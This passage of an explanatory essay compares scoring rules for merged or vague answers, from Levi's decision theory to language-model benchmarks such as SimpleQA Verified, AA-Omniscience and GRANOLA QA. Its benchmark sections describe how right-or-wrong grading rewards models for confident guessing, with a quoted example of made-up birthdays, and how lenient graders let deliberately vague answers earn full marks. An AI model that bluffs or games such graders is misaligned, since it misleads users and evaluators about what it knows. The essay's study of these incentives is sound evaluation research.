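The merged answer has the higher expected score here under both u65 and u80. The credit an evaluator gives a pair determines how confident a system should be before it chooses between the two categories. If the categories have probabilities a and b, with a the larger, the pair beats the committed answer under u65 when 0.65 × (a + b) is greater than a, which means that the more likely category has less than 65% of the pair's combined probability. "Above" has 0.45 of the 0.85, or 53%, so the forecaster should merge. Under u80, the threshold is 80%.

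The obvious objection is that the evaluator has to choose the credit, because nothing in the data determines it. Zaffalon and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared a credal classifier with naive Bayes, a standard program that always commits to one category, on a two-category data set of chess endgames. Where the credal classifier named both categories, naive Bayes was right between 59% and 65% of the time, depending on how much training data it had. With a credit of 0.65 for naming both, the credal classifier came out slightly ahead, but with 0.60 the result leaned slightly towards naive Bayes.

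The choice is easier to defend if it reflects the consequences for a particular user, and some researchers let the user decide. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) offers a measure in which users set the trade-off between accuracy and precision.

A second problem is that risk aversion justifies a smaller bonus when there are many questions. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about the next diagnosis, with a trader, who makes many transactions a day and cares about the total. Over enough bets, a random guesser's total becomes nearly as predictable as a cautious program's, and the difference in utility shrinks towards zero. A developer who looks only at a model's average over thousands of test questions is like the trader, while someone who asks it one medical question is like the patient. The bonus therefore makes more sense as an allowance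 for users' risk aversion than as a correction to the average.

The bonus also rewards answers that carry no information. Under u65, naming all three categories always scores 0.467, which is more than the running example's forecaster expects from answering "above". An evaluator would therefore rate a system that always names all three categories higher than one that always commits to its most likely category.

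These versions also ignore how far off a wrong category is. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) extends them to cases where some errors deserve partial credit. It averages the credit each named category would have earned alone, then multiplies by a factor that grows with the size of the set. Suppose a neighbouring category earns half a mark. The expected marks are then 0.70 for "normal" and 0.65 for "above", which average 0.675. Without the extra factor, merging still can't score higher than the better single category, again because an average can't exceed its largest member. With the u65 factor for a pair, which is 1.3, the merged answer's expected mark rises to about 0.88.

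### Levi's rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi treated the choice of an answer as a gamble in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the rule. The inquirer wants an answer that is both probable and informative. Let P(E) be the probability that the set E contains the truth, and m(E) the share of the possibilities that E leaves open. Levi takes a weighted average of P(E) and 1 − m(E), with weight w on the probability. Dividing by w and dropping a constant doesn't change which answer is best, and leaves:

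Value of E = P(E) − q × m(E), where q = (1 − w)/w

Levi interprets q as the inquirer's boldness. A larger q makes it more costly to leave possibilities open.

Finding the best set is easy because both P and m add up over categories. If category i has probability pᵢ and share mᵢ, the value of E is the sum of pᵢ − q × mᵢ over the categories in E. Adding a category raises the total exactly when pᵢ is greater than q × mᵢ. The best answer therefore names every category whose probability exceeds q times its share, and no others. (A category exactly on the threshold makes no difference.)

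In Olsson's example, a chemist predicts the colour of a liquid and gives red a 90% chance, white 9% and blue 1%. Each colour has a share of one third. With q = 0.3 the threshold is 0.1, so the chemist should say "red". With q = 0.2 it falls to about 0.067, and the best answer becomes "red or white".

The rainfall forecaster's beliefs are more evenly spread, which makes a committed answer harder to justify:

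| Boldness | Threshold | "Above" | "Normal or above" | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.183 | 0 |
| q = 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.700 |

The best answer changes at q = 0.45, where the threshold equals the 0.15 chance of a dry season. The forecaster should name all three categories when q is lower and "normal or above" when q is higher. "Above" alone would be the best answer only if the threshold exceeded the 0.40 chance of a normal season, which requires q to be greater than 1.2.

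Levi requires q to be at most 1. An inquirer who accepts a contradiction, such as "the liquid is entirely red and entirely white", leaves no possibilities open and has no chance of being right, so both terms are zero. Suspending judgement has a value of 1 − q, so if q were greater than 1, accepting a contradiction would be better than suspending judgement. The equivalent requirement for an evaluator is that ruling out every category must never score better than "I don't know". If q = 0, any correct set gets full credit, and the inquirer never has a reason to go beyond what is already certain.

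An evaluator can use the formula as a score by replacing P(E) with 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. With q = 1 and the base rates as the shares, "normal or above" scores +1/3 if right and −2/3 if wrong, while "above" scores +2/3 and −1/3. Someone who knows nothing averages zero with any answer, so the score is equitable in the seasonal forecasters' sense. A wrong merged answer loses more than a wrong committed one because it was more likely to be right.

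The result depends heavily on how many categories there are. Ellinger and Groh let the possibilities be every day in a thousand years, so the 1960s are 1% of the window. For the model that is 60% sure of Obama's exact date of birth and 99% sure of the decade, Levi's rule with q = 1 then gives 0.60 for the date and 0.98 for the decade. Discounted accuracy also gives 0.60 for the date, but only about 0.0003 for the decade, because the decade contains 3,653 days. Ellinger and Groh's logarithmic credit gives the decade about 0.36. Levi's rule barely penalizes vagueness when the window is large. The logarithm seems the most reasonable of the three for dates, since a user who learns the decade has learned something but is still far from knowing the day.

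Olsson's own, more basic objection is that "red or white" is not a complete answer to someone who asks what colour the liquid is, because it won't satisfy them. Olsson says it answers a more modest question, which is what the strongest conclusion supported by the evidence is. Levi replies that anyone who insists on definite answers should have to show why partial doubt is worse. In an earlier theory, which Levi and Carl Hempel developed independently, the inquirer could only accept a single category or suspend judgement completely. A test that accepts only a specific answer or "I don't know" restricts an AI system in the same way. With q = 1, such a test would force the rainfall forecaster to say "above", which is worth 0.117, although "normal or above" is worth 0.183.

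Olsson and Levi can both be right about an AI evaluation, provided the evaluator tells the system which question to answer. A system asked "Which category is most likely?" should answer "above", while a system asked "What can you conclude?" may answer "normal or above".

### Crossing out wrong answers

Examiners have used a version of Levi's score since before his book was published. In the 1950s the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that test-takers cross out every option they think is wrong on a multiple-choice question, instead of ticking the one they think is right. They gain one point for each wrong option they cross out and lose n − 1 points if they cross out the right one, where n is the number of options.

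With three options, answering "normal or above" means crossing out "below". That gains one point if the season isn't dry and loses two if it is, so the forecaster expects 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. Answering "above" means crossing out two options, which gains two points in a wet season and loses a net one point otherwise, for an expected 0.35. Leaving all three in scores 0. These values are three times those under Levi's rule with q = 1. In general, an answer that keeps k of K options has an expected score of K × P(E) − k, which is K times Levi's value when each option has an equal share. Under both rules, the examinee maximizes the expected score by keeping every option they think has a better than 1/K chance.

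Scoring partial knowledge lets an examiner distinguish people whom ordinary marking treats alike. Someone who can rule out two of four options knows more than someone who can rule out none, but both may tick the wrong box. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) quotes a 1956 study by Coombs and colleagues that found "clear evidence for the existence of partial information" in such responses. The 2015 paper proposes that people paid to label data select every option that could possibly be correct, mainly because the extra options help show where the difficulty in a hard question lies. This amounts to a probability threshold of zero. It works if people can rule options out, but a forecaster who gives every category some chance would have to select them all.

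*The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) analysed six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice items and proved that misinformed people always have lower expected scores than completely ignorant ones. This property also makes sense for an AI evaluation, because a model that confidently rules out the truth can do more damage than one that answers "I don't know".

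None of the exam methods works best on every test. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) found that how well a method worked depended on the content of the test. An evaluator who adopts a partial-credit rule for one kind of question should therefore test it again before using it for another.

### Which merged answers can a score elicit?

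A directive such as "name every category with a better than one-third chance" is useful only if some score makes following it the best policy. In 2009, Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham worked out the conditions under which such a score exists. They considered multiple-choice questions about uncertain events, where the respondent picks one of the permitted answers, which can include "normal or above", and gets a payment that depends on that answer and the outcome.

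With three categories, each possible set of beliefs is a point in a triangle, and a directive divides the triangle into regions, each with its own answer. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, explain that a suitable score exists exactly when these regions form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each answer has a site and a weight, and each point belongs to the site with the smallest squared distance after subtracting an allowance that depends on the weight. The regions must have this form because an answer's expected score is a weighted sum of the forecaster's probabilities, so two answers tie along a straight line, and all these lines must be consistent with one table of scores.

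The directive "Name the most likely category" passes the test. In Borgwardt and Frongillo's example of sun, rain and snow, giving one point for a correct answer elicits the most likely category. Levi's threshold directive also passes, because Levi's score elicits it.

No scoring rule can reward forecasters for always following the instruction "Name the smallest set with at least an 80% chance", although it sounds just as reasonable. Suppose "above" is the favourite, and the forecaster should pick the likelier set if two of the same size qualify. The choice between "above" and "normal or above" depends only on whether the chance of "above" is under 80%, so their expected scores must differ by a fixed multiple of 0.80 minus that chance. The same is true of "above" and "below or above". Subtracting one difference from the other shows that the expected scores of the two pairs must also differ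 by a fixed multiple of 0.80 minus the chance of "above". But the choice between the pairs should depend on whether "normal" or "below" is likelier. The only multiple that avoids a contradiction is zero, which means the two pairs always have the same expected score and the forecaster has no reason to pick the right one.

So no score based only on the answer and the outcome can make forecasters follow the 80% directive in every case. An evaluator who wants 80% sets should ask for the probabilities and build the sets from them, or settle for a threshold on each category. For other directives, Borgwardt and Frongillo give a program that checks whether a suitable score exists.

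The scoring rule also determines what a reader can learn from a merged answer. If the system maximizes its expected score under Levi's rule with q = 1, "normal or above" means that each of those categories has at least a one-third chance and "below" has at most a one-third chance. Under u65, it means that the pair has at least a 72% chance and that neither category accounts for more than 65% of the pair's combined probability. Under discounted accuracy, a merged answer never has a higher expected score than the best single category, so a system that gives one is either choosing between tied options or not maximizing its expected score.

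### How people choose how precise to be

People often make this trade-off without a scoring rule. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people reporting from memory deliberately give coarser answers to avoid being wrong, while still trying to be informative.

When people know very little, a time range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to be informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they were free to be as coarse as they liked. If "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid choosing between a safe answer and an informative one. Any test that allows coarse answers should probably allow abstention too, since otherwise the missing option may cause some of the overprecision it measures.

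*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a 1995 paper by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, examines the same trade-off from the listener's side. In its three studies, people ranked estimates of quantities by preference. In one example, two judges estimate the number of countries in the United Nations, which was then 159. One says 140 to 150 and the other says 50 to 300. Most people preferred the first estimate, even though only the second contains the true number.

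Yaniv and Foster modelled such preferences by adding a penalty for error to a penalty for width:

Penalty = |truth − midpoint| / width + α × log(width)

Here α is the weight a person puts on precision. The narrow range has a width of 10 and an error term of 14/10 = 1.4, while the wide one has a width of 250 and an error term of 16/250 = 0.064. With natural logarithms, the narrow range has the lower penalty for anyone whose α is above about 0.42.

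Most of the set-based rules in this section can't reproduce that preference, because they give a range that just misses the same score as one that is far off. The 2026 extension of u65 and u80 is an exception, since it can give partial credit for a near miss. Ignoring distance suits unordered categories. For dates and quantities, though, most users probably wouldn't want "1900 to 1999" to get some credit for Obama's birth year and "1962" to get none.

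The listeners' preferences also help explain why people's ranges are usually too narrow. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that evaluators should consider how informative an estimate is to the person using it, as well as how well calibrated it is. A judge who gave the UN range of 50 to 300 would be better calibrated but not much help. However, the model describes which estimates people prefer after they have learned the truth. Someone who acts on "140 to 150" beforehand can't know that it misses, and might have preferred a warning.

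### Good guesses

Philosophers have recently tried to explain which merged answers sound reasonable. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) give the example of a student choosing a law school, with a 38% chance of Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale", "Yale or Harvard" and "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" are all natural guesses. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange one, even though it is more likely to be true than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%), as Dorst (2022) points out in a summary of the paper.

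Their explanation is that people weigh accuracy against informativeness. A true guess that rules out a share s of the possible answers is worth J to the power s, where J is at least 1 and measures how much the guesser values being specific, and a false guess is worth nothing. No value of J makes the strange guess the best one, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as many answers and has an 88% chance of being true. The same reasoning excludes "below or above" in the running example under every rule here that depends only on the number of categories, because "normal or above" has the same number of categories and is more likely.

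The rainfall forecaster's best guess is all three categories if J is below about 1.6, "normal or above" if J is between 1.6 and 6.7, and "above" if J is higher. Unlike Levi's rule, this one can recommend a committed answer to someone with these beliefs. Dorst and Mandelkern don't think that any particular J is correct, and Dorst says that neither the cautious guesser nor the bold one is making a mistake. That is plausible for conversation, but an evaluator who compares several systems has to apply the same J to all of them and tell them its value.

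Counting possible answers also makes the best guess depend on how the evaluator divides the categories. Suppose J is 10, so the forecaster should say "above". If the evaluator now splits "below" into "dry" and "very dry", making four categories, the best guess changes to "normal or above" even though the forecast has not changed. An evaluator can prevent this by using base rates, instead of counting categories, to measure the share of outcomes that a guess rules out.

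Other philosophers accept the general idea but not Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper argues that the formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes a different way to trade accuracy against specificity. In *Better permissible guesses*, Linnemann and Azhar (2024) give a minimal account that doesn't use the utility theory behind the formula.

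In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) propose a rival to the trade-off account, treating a guess as a compressed message about the speaker's probabilities. On this view, "normal or above" is a good guess if a listener can use it to reconstruct roughly what the forecaster believes.

An evaluator can turn that idea into a score by treating a merged answer as an even split between its categories and applying the Brier score. Subtracting the Brier penalty from 1 gives a set of k categories a score of 1/k if it is right and −1/k if it is wrong. This is discounted accuracy with a penalty for errors, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a bonus. The forecaster now expects −0.10 for "above", 0.35 for "normal or above" and 0.333 for all three, so merging two categories is the best policy after all. Its lead over naming all three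 is small and disappears if the probability of "normal or above" falls to five-sixths, the same threshold as under the ranked probability score.

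## How do language-model benchmarks grade coarse, vague and multiple answers?

Most language-model benchmarks grade answers with another language model instead of these formulas. The grader compares each answer with a reference answer and assigns one of three or four grades, such as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Whether merging categories improves a system's score then depends on which grade a merged answer gets, which varies between benchmarks.

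### SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut this set to 1,000 questions, partly by removing near-duplicates and unreliable reference answers, and clarified the grader's instructions. One question is on what day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, and the answer is June 24, 1896.

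A model may mention several candidates as long as it "eventually commits to a single candidate answer", which the grader then marks. If the model never chooses, the grader should mark the question as not attempted, even if the right answer is on the list. Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent models from gaining by listing guesses.

Vague answers also count as not attempted. In one example, the reference answer is 120,000 citations, and anything from 118,000 to 122,000 is acceptable. "More than 50k" is true but is graded not attempted. "100k" is graded incorrect, but a model can change that grade to not attempted by adding "around".

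The rules are less clear for a coarser answer such as "1896", and the instructions contain no example of one. The year doesn't contradict the full date, which suggests "not attempted". But "Malia" alone is incorrect when the question asks for the names of Obama's children, and a grader could reasonably mark a year alone incorrect too.

When the answer is a number, the evaluators merge nearby values themselves. They require an exact match for small counts but allow about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. The number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, so any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct, including 8,333, which the old grader rejected. Adding these ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, without any improvement in the model.

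The headline score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, it simplifies to:

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

Attempting one more question raises F1 only if the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. This threshold is never above 50% and is lower for weaker models. In September 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F1 of 55.6%, so it stood to gain from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and scored 28.3%, which put its threshold at 14%. If it had also guessed on all the other questions and got 20% of them right, its score would have risen to 32.1%.

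(All the models in these results are now several generations old. The results are still useful for showing how the scores behave.)

Haas and colleagues use "hedged" for the share of questions graded as unattempted, which was 64.5% for Claude Opus 4. That figure combines refusals, lists of possible answers that don't settle on one, and true but vague answers, so a reader can't tell from it how often the model knew something useful.

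### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis added a fourth grade. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test models on 6,000 questions from 42 topics, including law, health and software. An answer is partially correct if it is "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail". Their main score is:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

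The index scores both partially correct answers and abstentions as zero, so a model has no reason to give a coarse answer instead of "I don't know", and a small reason not to, because the coarse answer could be wrong. In the running example, the forecaster's expected score for "above" is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 before multiplying by 100. If the grader calls "normal or above" partially correct when it is true and incorrect when it is false, its expected score is −0.15. The forecaster does best by answering "I don't know", which scores 0, even though "normal or above" would be right 85% of the time.

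A list of possible answers also gets no credit if the model says it doesn't know. In one of the grader's examples, a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grade is "not attempted", even though Ginet is right.

The boundary between "partially correct" and "incorrect" matters more, because it is worth a full mark. It is hard to locate from the examples:

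| Reference answer | Model's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8 (million Btu per ton of coke) | 25 | Partially correct |
| 1.5.0 (a software version) | 1.5 | Incorrect |
| 28 (million dollars) | 28.1 million | Partially correct |
| 100 million (dollars) | 100.2 million | Correct |
| 1.73 m (a person's height) | 1.75 | Correct |

The instructions require version numbers to match exactly, which explains the second row. But the answers in the third and fourth rows both give more detail than the reference and get different grades. The last row breaks the instructions' rule that numbers must be correct to the reference answer's last significant figure.

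When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for Grok 4 and GPT-5, but it made fewer errors. A model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, though even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

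### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

AA-Omniscience penalizes errors because of an argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore beat one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. The paper reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with made-up facts.

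Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. They write that a student bluffing in an exam would likewise put "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn", because only an exact date can earn the mark.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of:

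p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of their index might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the threshold to one third.

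Kalai and colleagues think models should be told the threshold. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. If it is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. AA-Omniscience doesn't state a threshold. Its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better.

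The paper also recommends adding the penalty to existing benchmarks, because a few specialized tests won't change much if the well-known leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. This seems right about incentives. Some exams for people have used similar penalties. India's engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

But the derivation assumes that the model either gives one answer or abstains. If the model can also choose how broad its answer is, it can raise p by giving a broader answer, without learning anything. The table gives expected scores for the rainfall forecaster when the grader accepts any answer that contains the outcome.

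| Threshold | Penalty | "Above" | "Normal or above" | All three | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4.50 | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |

An answer that names all three categories gives the user no more information than "I don't know", but it earns full marks while "I don't know" earns nothing. Raising the penalty for wrong answers makes this worse, because it lowers the expected score of every answer that could be wrong. A benchmark can prevent this by counting merged answers as abstentions, as SimpleQA Verified mostly does, but then a partly informative answer such as "sometime in autumn" scores no higher than "I don't know".

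Kalai and colleagues concede that the grades "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete. They mention omitting details as another way to signal uncertainty, but they limit their analysis to whether a model should answer at all.

### Reference answers at several levels

A benchmark can also give coarse answers a grade of their own, as Yona and colleagues did in 2024 with GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". They started from an existing set of questions about people, places and organizations, and looked up a short description of each in Wikidata. Google's language model PaLM 2-L then used the descriptions to list the correct answers to each question from fine to coarse. For where Fiona Lewis was born, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. The final set has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each.

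The researchers checked 358 of these answers by hand and found all of them factually correct. About 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" when the question asked which music label represents a singer. In another 9% the order was wrong, as when "a public university" came before "a public university in Utah".

GRANOLA QA reports two numbers. Accuracy is the share of attempted questions on which the answer matches any level of the list. Informativeness gives an answer that matches level i a weight of:

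exp(−λ × (i − 1))

λ sets how quickly credit falls as answers get coarser. Wrong answers and abstentions get zero. If λ is 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37.

These weights depend only on an answer's place in the list, so they change with the number of levels PaLM wrote. When asked where the sculptor Marcel Gaumont died, PaLM answered Paris, then the surrounding region, Île-de-France, then France. "France" therefore earns 0.37, but it would have earned 0.61 if PaLM had left out the region. Weights based on how far an answer narrows the possibilities, like the logarithmic credit that Ellinger and Groh used for dates, don't have this problem.

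For models that answered normally, GRANOLA grading, which accepts coarse answers, gave accuracy only about five points higher than standard grading, because the models seldom gave coarse answers. Yona and colleagues then tried DRAG, which samples several answers from the model and asks a language model what they have in common. For Mark Bils's birth date, that should be "1958". With DRAG, accepting coarse answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

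The fairest comparison for DRAG is with telling the model that it may say "I don't know". Both approaches reduced PaLM 2-M's errors from 50% of questions to between 35% and 37%. When told it could abstain, the model did so on up to 20% of questions and gave coarse correct answers on about 5%. With DRAG, it abstained on 7% and gave coarse correct answers on 20%, so users got more information with a similar reduction in errors.

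Under standard grading, accuracy fell steeply as the people and places in the questions became less well known, but with DRAG and GRANOLA grading it levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know coarser facts about rare subjects, though they acknowledge that some of this may be guessing. A model can say "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name and often be right, but it has much less chance of guessing the city. GRANOLA's weights don't correct for this, because they don't depend on how easy each level is to guess for a particular name.

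Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to images in *Reliability-Prioritized Fine-Grained Generation*. Each image in their benchmark, GranFact, contains several objects, with expert-checked labels running from coarse to fine. The benchmark scores whether a model describes each object correctly and, if so, how specific the description is. They show in theory and in tests that finer descriptions are more likely to be wrong, and conclude that a model should give the finest description that is still reliable.

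### Accepting every true answer

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, start from the accuracy that a user wants and make answers only as vague as that requires. All three had also worked on CORE, the method that discounts trivial claims. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to a question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and group those with the same meaning.
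2. Start with the most common answer and add similar ones, to make a series of larger and larger sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
3. Have GPT-4o write a claim for each set that covers the answers in it and excludes the rest.
4. On half of the test questions, find how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover to reach the chosen accuracy, then apply that number to the other half.

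Similarity matters more than frequency in the second step because of the third. "2019 or 2020" is easy to describe as a period, while a set of scattered answers may have no natural description. The smallest-set directive would instead add the most probable category first.

The method kept accuracy on the second half of the questions within the guaranteed range, both on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions that people had typed into Google. Accuracy also stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, so the method wasn't making answers much vaguer than its target required. When the researchers simply asked Llama to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever level of confidence they requested.

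However, the guarantee covers only whether an answer is true. To measure accuracy, Jiang and colleagues rewrote SimpleQA's grading instructions so that no answer would be marked wrong for being too general. If the reference answer is "Lion", the new grader accepts "Living thing" and even "Something". If the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, it accepts "Somebody wrote it". It also accepts a list if any item on it is correct.

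Some of the resulting answers are uninformative. The researchers trained Llama to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. It sensibly left "The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776" unchanged at every level, and at the middle level it usefully reduced a footballer's full birth date to "1994". At the highest level, however, it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a typical birthdate, and it gave a cricketer's number of one-day internationals as "a positive integer".

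This grading also undermines one of the paper's main results, that the method makes a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The paper's GPT-4o figure, 38.2%, comes from SimpleQA's original grading, which doesn't count coarse answers as correct. The small model's answers were scored by the lenient grader, and GPT-4o had written the coarser ones.

### Measuring detail without a reference answer

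If a grader accepts every true answer, the evaluator needs a separate measure of how much detail the answers contain. GRANOLA QA requires a list of levels of detail for each question, but *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that works on any text. Its scores run from 0 to 100, with lower scores for finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

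Granuscore uses a model that places words and phrases in an abstract space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. Granuscore measures a phrase's distance from the centre and from 999 fixed reference points. A second program, trained on the GRANOLA lists, turns these distances into a score. A sentence's score is the average of its phrases' scores.

The researchers tested Granuscore on GRANOLA lists held out of training. Given two answers to the same question, it ranked the more specific one first 89% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini. It put a question's whole list in order 74% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini often gave several answers the same level, so it couldn't rank them. Ranking answers by word count did barely better than chance, so a longer answer isn't necessarily more detailed.

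They then scored answers to 16,689 questions from four datasets, including SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and FACTS Parametric. FACTS Parametric comes from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), and its questions reflect what users ask about. The models were OLMo 3 7B, DeepSeek V3.2 and three sizes of Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
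| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |

Wrong answers were more detailed than correct ones. This could be because models make up details, but the questions behind the wrong answers were also more detailed, by a slightly larger margin, and called for much finer answers, so the models may have been worse at harder questions. The gap between the model's answer and the reference answer was about 20 points for wrong answers and 24 for abstentions, so it doesn't separate falsehood from vagueness either. Used alone to predict whether an answer would fail, the gap scored 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

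Granuscore is also unlikely to detect an explicit list of answers. Because it averages over phrases, "August 4 or August 5, 1961" should score about the same as either date alone, although it merges two categories. An evaluator could use Granuscore to detect coarse answers such as "a sportsman", but would need another rule for lists such as "Tony Hawk or Steve Caballero".

### Strict and lenient grading

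The same answer can pass one test and fail another. The table shows how answers to "When was Obama born?" fare under four sets of rules, assuming that the evaluator wants the full date.

| Answer | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience | GRANOLA QA | Conformal linguistic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1961" | Probably not attempted | Partially correct or incorrect | Correct, with reduced weight | Correct |
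| "August 4 or August 5, 1961" | Not attempted | Unclear, unless the model says it doesn't know | Depends on word overlap | Correct |
| "On some day or other" | Not attempted | Unclear | Wrong | Correct |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Left out of accuracy, zero informativeness | Not attempted |

In conversation, a model can also merge several ways of responding. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies what an assistant should do when a user's preferences may have changed. If a user says she likes savoury food and later mentions exploring bakeries, the assistant could act on the old preference, ask an open question, check whether the preference still holds, offer options without committing, or update to a new preference. In a study of 500 dialogues, people chose the response that acted on the preference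 90% of the time when the preference was well established, 9% when it had become uncertain and 6% when the user had revised it.

The assistant can also combine several of these strategies, by recommending a savoury restaurant and asking whether she would rather have cake. Dey and colleagues grade a response by its dominant strategy, the one that appears most strongly. Otherwise, a response that combined enough strategies could count as appropriate in every situation.

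The choice of grading rule makes a large difference. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, when the preference was uncertain, acting on the old preference was the dominant strategy in 59% of responses and appeared in 91%. A strict grader that rejected any response containing an unsuitable strategy would pass at most 9%. A lenient grader that accepted any response containing a suitable strategy would pass at least as many as one that judged only the dominant strategy. The strict and lenient rows below show limits derived from the paper's figures.

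| Grading rule | Preference established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | At most 83% | At most 9% | At most 14% |
| Dominant strategy | 83% | 37% | 48% |
| Lenient | 90% | At least 37% | At least 48% |

The models recognized good responses much more often than they wrote them. For uncertain preferences, they picked a suitable response 82% of the time when choosing from four, two of which were suitable. This gap between choosing and writing would shrink under a lenient grading rule and grow under a strict one.

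Grading a response by its dominant strategy is a reasonable compromise for conversation, where the user may want a recommendation followed by a question. It works less well for factual answers such as "1961, possibly August 4", which has no obvious dominant part. A grader would have to decide whether the model had committed to the day.

### How well do model graders detect vagueness?

All of these rules need a grader that can recognize a vague answer. To find weak points, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each response ten times with its randomness turned up, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Two of the four patterns they found concerned whether the model had answered at all. In one example, the question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, and the reference answer was seven. The model replied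 that the series gives no exact number but that he had been there a very long time. The grades were inconsistent on whether this counted as an attempt.

Haas and colleagues added examples of such evasions to the instructions. The test shows where the grader was unstable, but not how often it is wrong at normal settings, because the added randomness exaggerates disagreement.

Jackson and colleagues compared several graders, including GPT-5, with human marking and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with people best. They also found that scores barely changed when they repeated the test ten times. This suggests that chance variation is small, but it doesn't show that the grading is accurate, because a grader that always confused "partially correct" with "incorrect" would be just as stable.

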